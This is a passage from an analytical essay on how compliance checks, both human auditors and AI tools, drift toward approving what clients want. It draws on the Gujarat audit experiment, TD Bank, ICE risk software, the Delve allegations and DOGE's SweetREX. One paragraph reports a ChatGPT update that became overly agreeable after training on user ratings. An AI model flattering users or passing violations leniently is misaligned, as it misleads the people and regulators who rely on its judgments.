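Waldman's evidence is stronger on the early steps of legal endogeneity than on the last one. The interviews show how vendors and their customers understand the law, but not how often courts will accept the result or whether companies that use the software invade people's privacy more or less than companies that don't.

Software can speed up the middle step. Human programs spread as personnel managers copied one another, with variations. If one vendor sells the same check to 5,000 companies, and its engineers decide that a "prompt" response means one within 30 days, then 30 days becomes industry practice as soon as the customers install the update. This can happen without anyone lobbying for that reading or even noticing it. A company that takes 29 days can then tell a judge that it did what everyone does.

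### Can outsiders see whether an AI check works?

An AI check could weaken Krawiec's argument, because software is easier to test than a training course. Nobody can rerun last year's ethics seminar to find out whether it would have stopped a particular bribe. But if a company keeps the version of the software it used, a regulator can run 50 known unlawful shipments through it and count how many it approves. A check that wrongly approves one in ten unlawful shipments has a 99.5 percent chance of approving at least one of the 50. Logs can also show which flags managers overrode and what happened next, which a court could never learn from a code of conduct.

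However, the test would measure the software, not the company. Staff may enter false facts or keep the riskiest shipments out of the system, as companies avoided reporting mergers by sizing them to fall below the threshold. A company that knows which cases the regulator will use can also prepare for them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Regulators had been testing those cars for years before the fraud came out in 2015, because researchers had measured emissions on the road.

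AI also makes it easier to look compliant. A thick file used to be weak evidence of effort, because someone had to spend hours writing a memo on the facts of a particular deal. An AI model can write one in a minute for every deal a company does, with relevant cases and a sensible discussion of the risks, whether or not anyone intends to read it. A judge who accepts any reasonable policy would readily accept these memos.

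In the earlier example, if AI cuts the cost of the look-alike program from $100,000 to $5,000 and changes nothing else, courts would have to recognize about 80 percent of look-alikes, instead of 70, before the effective program became the better buy. If AI also halves the cost of the effective program to $400,000, they would need to recognize only about 40 percent. The optimists who expect AI to make compliance cheap could therefore be right that more companies will choose effective programs. But cheaper software doesn't replace the profit a company gives up when it stops breaking the law. If that profit is large, the look-alike stays attractive unless courts get better at spotting look-alikes.

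Courts and regulators could judge compliance software better by testing it. They would need the version in use at the time, the facts staff entered, and test cases the company didn't choose. A judge ruling on an employer's request to end a case before trial usually has none of these, only the papers the two sides have filed.

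## Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

The third premise of the argument for drift is that the party being checked, or a seller it pays, chooses and adjusts the check. In the case of sellers, this matters only if depending on the customer changes what they find. The best evidence on whether it does comes from human auditors and inspectors.

Auditor capture occurs when an auditor's findings are biased toward the interests of the party it audits. This can happen without a bribe or even a conversation between them.

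### Why auditors lean toward their clients

The simplest reason an auditor might go easy on a client is the fee. Suppose an auditor makes $50,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for another ten years. If an honest report would drive the client away, it would cost the auditor $500,000 in fees. If a false report has a 2 percent chance of leading to $10 million in penalties and lost business, it would cost the auditor only $200,000 on average.

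A client can threaten to leave only if another auditor will take the work. Competition among auditors makes the threat credible and gives them a reason to become known for leniency.

An auditor may also sell the client other services. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted what else auditors can sell to the public companies they audit. Research is mixed on whether fees for other services compromise audits. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002) found no sign that the fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

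Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before, or if the factory, rather than the company buying its goods, paid for the audit.

Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2006) argue that much of this bias is unconscious. An auditor who wants to keep a client looks harder for reasons to accept its figures than for reasons to reject them, and becomes a little more lenient each year without noticing. In 2002, Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for another company that did business with it. Although the relationship was hypothetical,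 the first group was about 30 percent more likely to find the accounting acceptable.

If the bias is unconscious, threatening auditors with punishment may not help much, because they believe their reports. The bias might even survive a change in who pays them. An experiment in India tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity.

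The system had strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. But factories still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and mostly gave them only a cursory review.

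Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other factories kept the old system. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
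2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

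Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, such as soot and dust. The engineers found that 59 percent did.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. If auditors reported readings they never took, unconscious bias can't explain those readings.

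| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with engineers | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reforms eliminated about 80 percent of the false passes. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that weren't paying them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

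About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

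The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution could fall without much change in this share because many factories were so far over the limit that they could halve their pollution and still break the law. For one measure of organic waste, factories whose water received no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter against a limit of 30. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and they made the largest cuts.

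Honest audits constrained the factories even though the law and the penalties stayed the same, but only where an honest report was likely to lead to serious punishment. Similarly, an accurate compliance check may do little to reduce a firm's moderate violations if the regulator ignores them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed factory got all of them. The changes probably depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without re-measurement a factory could bribe an assigned auditor. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own.

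### Competing to say yes

Competition usually makes businesses serve their customers better. Customers of a vehicle inspection station want their cars to pass, so competition can lead stations to pass cars whose exhaust harms other people.

Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. Those stations were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, so leniency helped them keep business. New stations seem to have used leniency to attract customers, perhaps because state limits on what they could charge left little room to compete on price. The researchers didn't assign competitors at random, so neighborhoods may have differed in ways they couldn't measure. But the loss of failed customers is what one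 would expect if drivers were looking for stations that would pass their cars.

Inspectors can cheat on an emissions test even though a machine takes the readings. They can connect the machine to a cleaner car and record the result under the customer's license plate.

Bond ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays, because two rating agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated in different years. Moody's did so in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in large fees.

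S&P's earlier ratings might have been too harsh, so the higher ones weren't necessarily less accurate. But Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that found a similar pattern. The gap between the ratings of an agency paid by companies and those of one paid by investors was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

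Concern for their reputation can keep auditors honest if the people who rely on their opinions can find out when one is wrong and care enough to look, because nobody will pay for an opinion that isn't believed. If those people only need a document for their files, a lenient auditor can keep its customers for years.

### The Delve affair

Many software companies can't sell to large businesses without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. The law doesn't require one, but as Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, only a licensed accounting firm can do the work. Vendors of compliance automation software help companies prepare, and they advertise the report as a way to win sales. One vendor sent an LED truck through New York's Tech Week to warn startups that a potential customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report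 they didn't have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*).

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to make companies compliant within days. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers to say that Delve had left their confidential audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for one of those customers published a long accusation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026).

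DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking. Delve also allegedly gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. If this is true, the customer got its report quickly, Delve and the auditors got paid, and the businesses that trusted the report bore the risk.

The leaked files are stronger evidence than the author's word, because other people can examine them. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same sentence about scanning devices. Oliver mentions that 321 of 322 public Delve pages listed identical controls. On their own, these findings might only mean that Delve used a template.

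Identical test results are harder to explain. In 259 of the leaked reports, the auditor was supposed to have tested how well the controls worked over a period of time. According to all 259, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the company had described its systems.

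However, these were drafts, and an auditor could have done real tests before signing. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report and found that only a digital signature had changed. It says the same is true of the other companies in the leak. Hundreds of genuine audits would probably have led to at least some changes in the text.

Delve denies the accusations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the December email's claims were false and their reports were valid, but he confirmed that a document with links to draft audit reports had been public. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders repeated their denial on April 3. They also allege that someone bought access to Delve's platform to steal data, according to *Delve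 sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the reports were genuine.

Delve also said that it had halted all automation that interacts with audits, was rebuilding its network of auditors, and would give active customers free new audits. An innocent company might take these steps to calm its customers, so taking them isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

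Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave. Its chief executive cited a breakdown of trust, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Inc. reports that several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of Context AI, a startup that later disclosed an incident. Companies with genuine audits also have security incidents, so this is weak evidence that the certifications were unsound. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but does not name a court. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

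Parts of DeepDelver's account of the sales process resemble what happened in Gujarat. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $13,000 and said it would lose money if it went any lower. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and 200 hours of security testing. DeepDelver also approached people at two audit firms directly, and one offered both audits for less than $2,000. It is hard to see how anyone could properly examine a company's security for that price. Delve's staff reportedly also reassured the customer that Delve had never failed an audit, which would have worried a buyer who wanted to find its own security problems.

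The affair also shows that a passing report can fail to give cover. According to DeepDelver, many large businesses accepted the customer's report without reading it, but stricter ones asked for the evidence behind it, and the customer lost several deals because it had none. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. Those companies might say they trusted Delve in good faith, but DeepDelver's employer would struggle to make that argument because it adopted Delve's ready-made policies knowing they were inaccurate.

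DeepDelver says the product contained almost no real AI, only forms that Delve had already filled in. The affair is therefore evidence about companies that sell compliance, but very little evidence about how AI models judge compliance.

### An auditor with no career to protect

Replacing a human auditor with an AI model could remove some of the causes of capture, especially familiarity, where an auditor grows fond of a firm's staff over repeated reviews. A model has no salary to lose and no promotion or consulting contract to gain, and it can be run without any memory of earlier reviews.

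But the company that sells the model still has customers who can leave, and those customers can compare AI products more easily than they can compare human auditors. A firm can secretly test three AI products on last year's business and buy the most lenient one, which it couldn't do with human auditors.

A hypothetical firm tests two products on 1,000 past transactions, 50 of which were unlawful. The first product flags 45 unlawful transactions and 15 lawful ones. The second flags 15 unlawful and 5 lawful. The firm doesn't know which transactions were unlawful, so it sees only that the first product would hold up 60 transactions and the second 20. If it investigates the flags, it will find that three quarters are correct for both products. The second looks just as accurate and holds up a third as many transactions, but it misses 35 of the 50 violations.

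The market can become more lenient even if no vendor loosens its product. Suppose a strict vendor wrongly passes 5 percent of unlawful transactions and a lenient one wrongly passes 20 percent. Each starts with 100 customers of the same size, and each year a tenth of the strict vendor's customers switch to the lenient one. After five years, the strict vendor has 59 customers and the lenient one has 141. The share of unlawful transactions passed across the market has risen from 12.5 to 15.6 percent.

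The vendor's staff can also reintroduce unconscious bias. When a customer complains about a flag, an engineer has to decide whether the model made a mistake. If the case is ambiguous and the vendor wants to keep the customer, the engineer is in much the same position as the auditors in Bazerman's experiment.

A vendor with 5,000 customers can afford to lose the revenue from one, unlike a small audit firm. It also has more to lose from a scandal, since a single flaw could affect all 5,000 at once. Both make it easier for the vendor to refuse a customer who asks for special treatment, but they help less when most customers want the same thing, such as fewer holds on their transactions.

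There is little direct evidence about AI vendors, and the closest example comes from outside compliance. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because the model had become too eager to agree with users. The company said that one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update had done well in trials with users. Users liked agreement, so training on their ratings could produce this behavior without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A vendor that trained a compliance model on its customers' ratings would run the same risk.

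The rest is inferred from human auditors, and some of these inferences are safer than others. S&P's ratings rose when the firms it rated began paying it. Customers also pay AI vendors, whether a person or a model produces the finding. The findings on familiarity depend on human relationships and probably don't apply to a model. No published study appears to have measured whether AI compliance products become more lenient when their vendors face more competition. Researchers could find out by running every major product each year on the same few hundred cases, whose answers only they know, and checking whether the products with the most false passes gain customers.

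## How institutions set a check to approve

A firm can buy good compliance software from an honest vendor and still influence what it finds. Suppose an exporter installs a check that flags 90 percent of unlawful shipments. The exporter could run only its largest shipments through the software, or remove "refuse" from the software's possible answers. It could let every shipment leave unless someone objects within a day, and require a page of reasons for each objection. The software would be as accurate as before, but more unlawful shipments would leave.

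The exporter would be using four settings: what the check looks at, which answers it may give, what happens by default, and how much effort it takes to disagree. There are documented examples from a bank, an immigration agency and a housing department. These came to light through a prosecution, a lawsuit and a request for public records, so they can't be used to estimate how common such settings are.

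### What the check looks at

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report them to the Treasury. Large banks use software that compares transactions with a set of rules, called scenarios. One scenario might pick out accounts that receive a lot of cash and quickly send it elsewhere. When a transaction fits a scenario, the software issues an alert and an analyst decides whether to investigate.

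In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted as part of its plea, from about 2011 the bank's software did not examine domestic electronic transfers between banks, most checks, or transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software skipped 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value, or more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion.

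A transaction that the software never examines goes ahead as if it had passed. If software catches 90 percent of the suspicious transactions it examines, but examines only 8 percent of all transactions, it will catch about 7 percent of the suspicious ones, assuming they are spread evenly. A regulator who tested the software on known cases could still measure a 90 percent catch rate. To discover that most transactions went unexamined, the regulator would have to compare the number the bank processed with the number the software examined.

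The innocent explanation is cost control. By law, banks are supposed to concentrate on the greatest risks, and the unmonitored transactions included many low-risk ones. The Justice Department's figures imply that unmonitored transactions averaged about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for monitored ones. The bank's old technology also made it hard to add monitoring scenarios.

But the bank never systematically reviewed whether these exclusions made sense. In 2012 it raised its own risk rating for domestic electronic transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed scenarios to fill the gap, but an executive rejected them. Other employees raised the problem in 2019 and 2020, also without success. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering program in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while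 its profits rose about 26 percent.

Nearly all of the few changes TD made to the software reduced the number of alerts. The bank added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, and it removed at least nine during the period the plea covers. For payments involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". From 2018 through 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios to see whether they were missing suspicious activity.

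TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a check can formally cover a type of payment and almost never flag it. TD began offering Zelle in 2017 and in August 2020 added it to two existing monitoring scenarios, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days. Zelle payments alone could never trigger the first scenario, and they could trigger the second only if a customer used more than 90 percent of the monthly limit in five days. In July 2021, TD executives told a federal bank regulator that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. Later that year, the bank shelved a project to write suitable scenarios because it saw no "exposed risk or regulatory need".

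Large cash transactions by businesses provide the best evidence of what broader monitoring would have changed. In about 2011, TD switched off several scenarios for monitoring these transactions, intending to improve them, and left them off until late 2022. Meanwhile, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank without triggering alerts. The leader of one network, Da Ying Sze, had tried many banks and chose TD for most of his money because its policies were by far the most permissive.

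Broader monitoring would have produced more alerts, but TD might not have acted much more often. In 2013 TD paid $37.5 million in penalties for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme, even though its software had issued numerous alerts. Throughout 2020, an executive received reports that singled out the Sze network's companies for their enormous purchases of bank checks. She didn't read them carefully because she thought other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Even if TD had stopped Sze, he might have taken some of the money to another bank.

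The program gave TD some cover for a time. It had an experienced officer in charge, written policies and working software, and parts of it "appeared adequate on paper". Regulators kept finding faults, but after 2013 the bank avoided another major penalty for about a decade. The cover then failed, and TD agreed to pay $1.8 billion in criminal penalties and accept an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Its total bill was about $3 billion, Courthouse News reports. It also agreed to cap the assets of its American banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

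The narrow scope eventually made the bank's position worse. In the plea agreement, which Toronto-Dominion Bank filed with securities regulators in its *6-K Current report (foreign)*, prosecutors cited the trillions of dollars in unmonitored transactions as one reason the offense was serious. But the people who chose the settings had benefited long before the bank paid. Two executives boasted in their self-assessments about staying within the flat budget, and both were promoted.

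The record suggests that TD made most of these decisions to control costs. The admitted facts don't suggest that senior executives wanted launderers as customers, although some branch employees took bribes. But controlling costs didn't make the decisions lawful. TD admitted that its failure to maintain an adequate program was willful, because it knew about the gaps and left them open.

### Which answers it may give

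When U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, the law often lets its officers either detain or release the person while the case continues. They may release people who show that they aren't dangerous and will probably attend their hearings. Since 2013, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to rate both risks and recommend a decision.

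A recommendation to detain can serve the same purpose as a passed compliance check, even though it isn't a formal finding that detention is lawful. It gives the agency a record to point to as evidence that it assessed the person individually, as the law requires.

According to a lawsuit that Judge Alvin Hellerstein summarized in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), ICE's risk assessment software could originally recommend release without bond, release on bond or detention without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in June 2017. After that, the software could rate someone as a low flight risk and a low danger to the public but could not recommend release.

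An ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the release recommendation from its software and said that staff could override the software's recommendations, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018), which relays a Reuters investigation. The software could still refer a case to a supervisor, and the government told the court that these referrals had become more frequent, so The Intercept (2020) slightly exaggerated when it described the software as rigged to offer only detention.

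David Hausman, then a doctoral student, analyzed ICE's decisions in New York for the plaintiffs:

| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bond, all cases | 16% | Under 2% |
| Given a bond, all cases | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases only | 53% | 96% |

The software change alone can't explain a drop this large. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* finds that officers began departing from the software's recommendations in February 2017, shortly after President Trump took office. Four months later, ICE removed the release option to match what officers were already doing.

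ICE had adjusted the software before to suit the officers whose judgment it was supposed to guide. *The Human Factor* examines 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, a period in which ICE used 19 versions of the software. It compares how often officers rejected recommendations for people rated low-risk and for people rated high-risk. According to the abstract, when the gap between these rates was larger, later versions scored people more punitively.

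*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used the suddenness of the June 2017 change to isolate its effect. Removing the release recommendation cut releases from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before, although the software could no longer recommend release for anyone. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone anyway. Hausman points out that ICE officers answer to their supervisors, unlike the independent judges who set bail in criminal cases.

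This is an unusually direct measure of how much the old software constrained officers. Out of every hundred people, it had led them to release about five whom they would otherwise have detained, and ICE ended that effect by deleting one answer. If releases fell from 10 to 5 percent, the share of people ICE detained can have risen by only about five percentage points. Any tripling of detentions in 2017, which Above the Law attributed to the change, must therefore have come mainly from other causes, such as more arrests.

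The software's use as cover depended on a distinction in immigration law. Courts can't review an officer's discretionary decision to detain a particular person, but they can stop an agency from refusing to exercise discretion at all. The government therefore had to show that officers were considering each person individually, and it cited the software as part of its proof. Its lawyers wrote that a supervisor made the final decision "after using a computerized risk assessment tool".

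Judge Hellerstein held that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the New York office had a policy of releasing almost nobody, and that ICE couldn't credibly deny what its own data strongly showed. In March 2020 he ordered the office to stop applying stricter standards for release than it had used before June 6, 2017. ICE had removed the release recommendation from its software but kept the risk ratings. This helped the plaintiffs, because the data still showed that the office was detaining nearly everyone the software rated as low-risk.

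By then the office had been detaining people this way for almost three years. According to the complaint, detainees waited weeks or months for a real chance to ask an immigration judge for release, and judges granted bond to about 40 percent of them. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs later accused ICE of continuing to use the altered software despite the order. Nguyen reports that the case ended in a settlement that guarantees people a fair assessment for release.

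The innocent explanation is that a new administration lawfully chose to detain more people. Under the statute, the government "may" detain or release them, and elections are supposed to change how agencies use such powers. ICE also said that 2,108 of its New York office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges, and that more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. Hellerstein replied that ICE hadn't claimed these figures changed sharply around 2017, when releases collapsed.

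The government also denied that a no-release policy existed and never defended one as lawful. It acknowledged that such a policy would conflict with the law, at least unless the agency first gave public notice and invited comments. ICE could edit the software without doing either. The record shows that ICE removed the release recommendation and that this reduced releases. It also supports Hellerstein's preliminary finding about the New York office, but he didn't rule that removing the recommendation was unlawful in itself.

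### The default and the effort of disagreeing

In the summer of 2025, DOGE, which had canceled the humanities grants earlier that year, offered the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) an AI tool for repealing regulations. The tool, SweetREX, is named after a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*. The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the slides and instructions through a public records request.

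The software compares each section of a department's regulations with the statutes behind it and enters its findings in a spreadsheet, one row per section. It marks YES or NO in a column headed "Statutorily Required". Staff then choose AGREE or DISAGREE, or EXCLUDE if the section should be left out of the exercise, perhaps because another rulemaking already covers it.

The instructions, in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, tell staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Someone who wants to keep a section that the software marked NO should write about three to four sentences, ideally explaining why it is essential. Someone who wants to delete a section marked YES needs about one. The choice also affects how much work follows:

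| Software's finding | Reviewer's choice | Explanation | Next task for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO, not required | Delete | None | A few administrative columns |
| NO, not required | Keep | 3–4 sentences | Look for parts to delete |
| YES, required | Delete | About 1 sentence | A few administrative columns |
| YES, required | Keep | None | Look for parts to delete |

Suppose the software marks 400 sections NO and a reviewer thinks 100 of them should stay. To disagree, the reviewer must write 300 to 400 sentences, then search those 100 sections for smaller deletions. Agreeing with the software about all 400 requires no writing. The reviewer can still disagree, but a busy one will probably do so only for the sections that matter most.

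The column's question, whether the statute requires the rule, also favors deletion. A statute might require a department to ensure that subsidized housing is safe, and the department might then require smoke detectors. If the statute doesn't mention smoke detectors, someone could reasonably answer NO. But that answer doesn't show that the rule is unlawful, because agencies can often choose among several ways to carry out a statute. Nor does it show that the department may lawfully repeal the rule without a good reason.

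DOGE's list of nine criteria "for determining compliance" mixes legal questions with political ones. The first four are legal and include whether a regulation has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute and whether it raises serious constitutional concerns. The next three, which the document describes as matters of "high-level policy", are whether the regulation imposes costs that appear to outweigh its public benefits, impedes things like innovation, or unduly burdens small businesses. The last two cover regulations that merely repeat a statute and those that treat people differently by race.

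An administration may consider costs and innovation when it decides which rules to repeal. The problem is calling the result compliance. If the software marks a fully authorized safety rule as noncompliant because it costs too much, a reader of the spreadsheet could mistake a policy disagreement for a legal defect.

DOGE said it had written more than 8,000 words of instructions for the model. One slide described the criteria as what the AI should "go after", and another was titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". The presentation also gave agencies reasons to want many deletions. According to the slides, the software would help agencies meet the president's target of cutting ten regulations for each new one, and its "evidence-backed flags" would "protect you in court".

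That last promise is an offer of cover, though it can also be read innocently. Courts expect an agency to explain why it is repealing a rule, so a record that accurately links each section to its statute would help a lawful repeal survive a challenge.

The same documents support a broader innocent reading, in which SweetREX is a drafting aid and lawyers stay in charge. They state repeatedly that policy and legal teams make all the decisions. Lawyers review and edit the draft rules before submitting them to the White House office that reviews regulations. For controversial repeals, the instructions recommend inviting public comments first. The slides also said that four DOGE lawyers had "vetted and endorsed" the tool, according to *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a Washington Post report.

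The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), which welcomes the project, calls the instruction to leave decisions to staff "a sage warning" but questions whether agencies will follow it. It also predicts that courts will examine how agencies used the software, and warns that they could strike down a rule over errors in the AI's work. The ruling on the humanities grants treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own, so HUD probably couldn't escape responsibility by blaming SweetREX. A challenger could even cite the spreadsheet as evidence that HUD had decided the outcome in advance.

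Neither counterfactual test is possible yet, because the documents don't show whether HUD rescinded any rule because the software recommended it. The Daily Beast reported that DOGE had used the software to delete more than a thousand regulations, including 1,083 at HUD. But according to a news report that News Sniffer preserved, the slides claimed only that HUD had made "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", and some of those may have been decisions to keep a section. In May 2026, FedScoop reported that the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, didn't settle the question either. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems didn't list SweetREX, and the department didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether it had used the software. No later report appears to have resolved this.

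The record shows that DOGE made deletion the default, made keeping a rule more work, and promoted the results partly as legal protection. It doesn't show that these settings changed any decision, or that HUD's lawyers would have missed an unlawful repeal. The ICE study gives some reason to expect an effect, since officers kept following the software after it stopped recommending release, but those officers were also under pressure from supervisors.

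HUD could measure the effect fairly easily by randomly giving half its reviewers a version of the spreadsheet that keeps sections by default and requires a one-sentence reason for keeping or deleting each one. It could then compare how many sections each group deletes. Lawyers who didn't know which version the reviewers had used could check a sample of the deletions. If the original version led to more deletions, and more of them were unlawful, the settings would be weakening the review.

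## How accurate AI legal judgments are and what repeated asking does to them

The fourth premise of the argument for drift is that people can get an AI check to approve an unlawful plan without telling it anything visibly false, and without relying on a slanted default or a missing answer. A model sometimes gets the law wrong even when nobody steers it, and staff can influence its answer through the facts they include, the hopes they express and the number of times they ask.

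### Questions with a settled answer

AI models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. According to Lawfare's workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 got no higher than a B when researchers gave it law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 got several A+s in 2025.

Checking compliance is a narrower task than a law student's, because it only requires comparing some facts with a rule. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on this task. The researchers had an AI agent search the web for real cases, such as court rulings and enforcement actions, under 74 laws and policies. The agent summarized 106,009 cases, and the researchers asked the models whether the conduct in each was permitted or prohibited.

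The best model, GLM-4.5, averaged about 94 percent on major laws such as the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on a score that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Leading models scored 95 to 97 percent on European financial rules, including those on money laundering. But on the AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, none of the four models the researchers compared reached 80 percent.

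These scores may overstate the models' accuracy. The agent knew how each case had ended when it summarized the facts, so its wording may contain clues to the outcome. One very small model outscored Grok 4.1, the model behind the agent, which would be surprising if the test required difficult legal reasoning. Also, about 62 percent of the cases were violations, whereas most of what a typical firm proposes is presumably lawful.

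Scores were much lower on another test that involved classifying cases as permitted or prohibited. In *Safety Compliance* (2025), the small model Qwen3-8B got 56 percent of AI Act cases and 65 percent of GDPR cases right, when guessing would get about half. Special training raised these figures to 67 and 77 percent. A vendor's claim of 94 percent accuracy therefore means little unless the buyer knows what the test contained.

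*PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT models sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes.

### Agreement with lawyers

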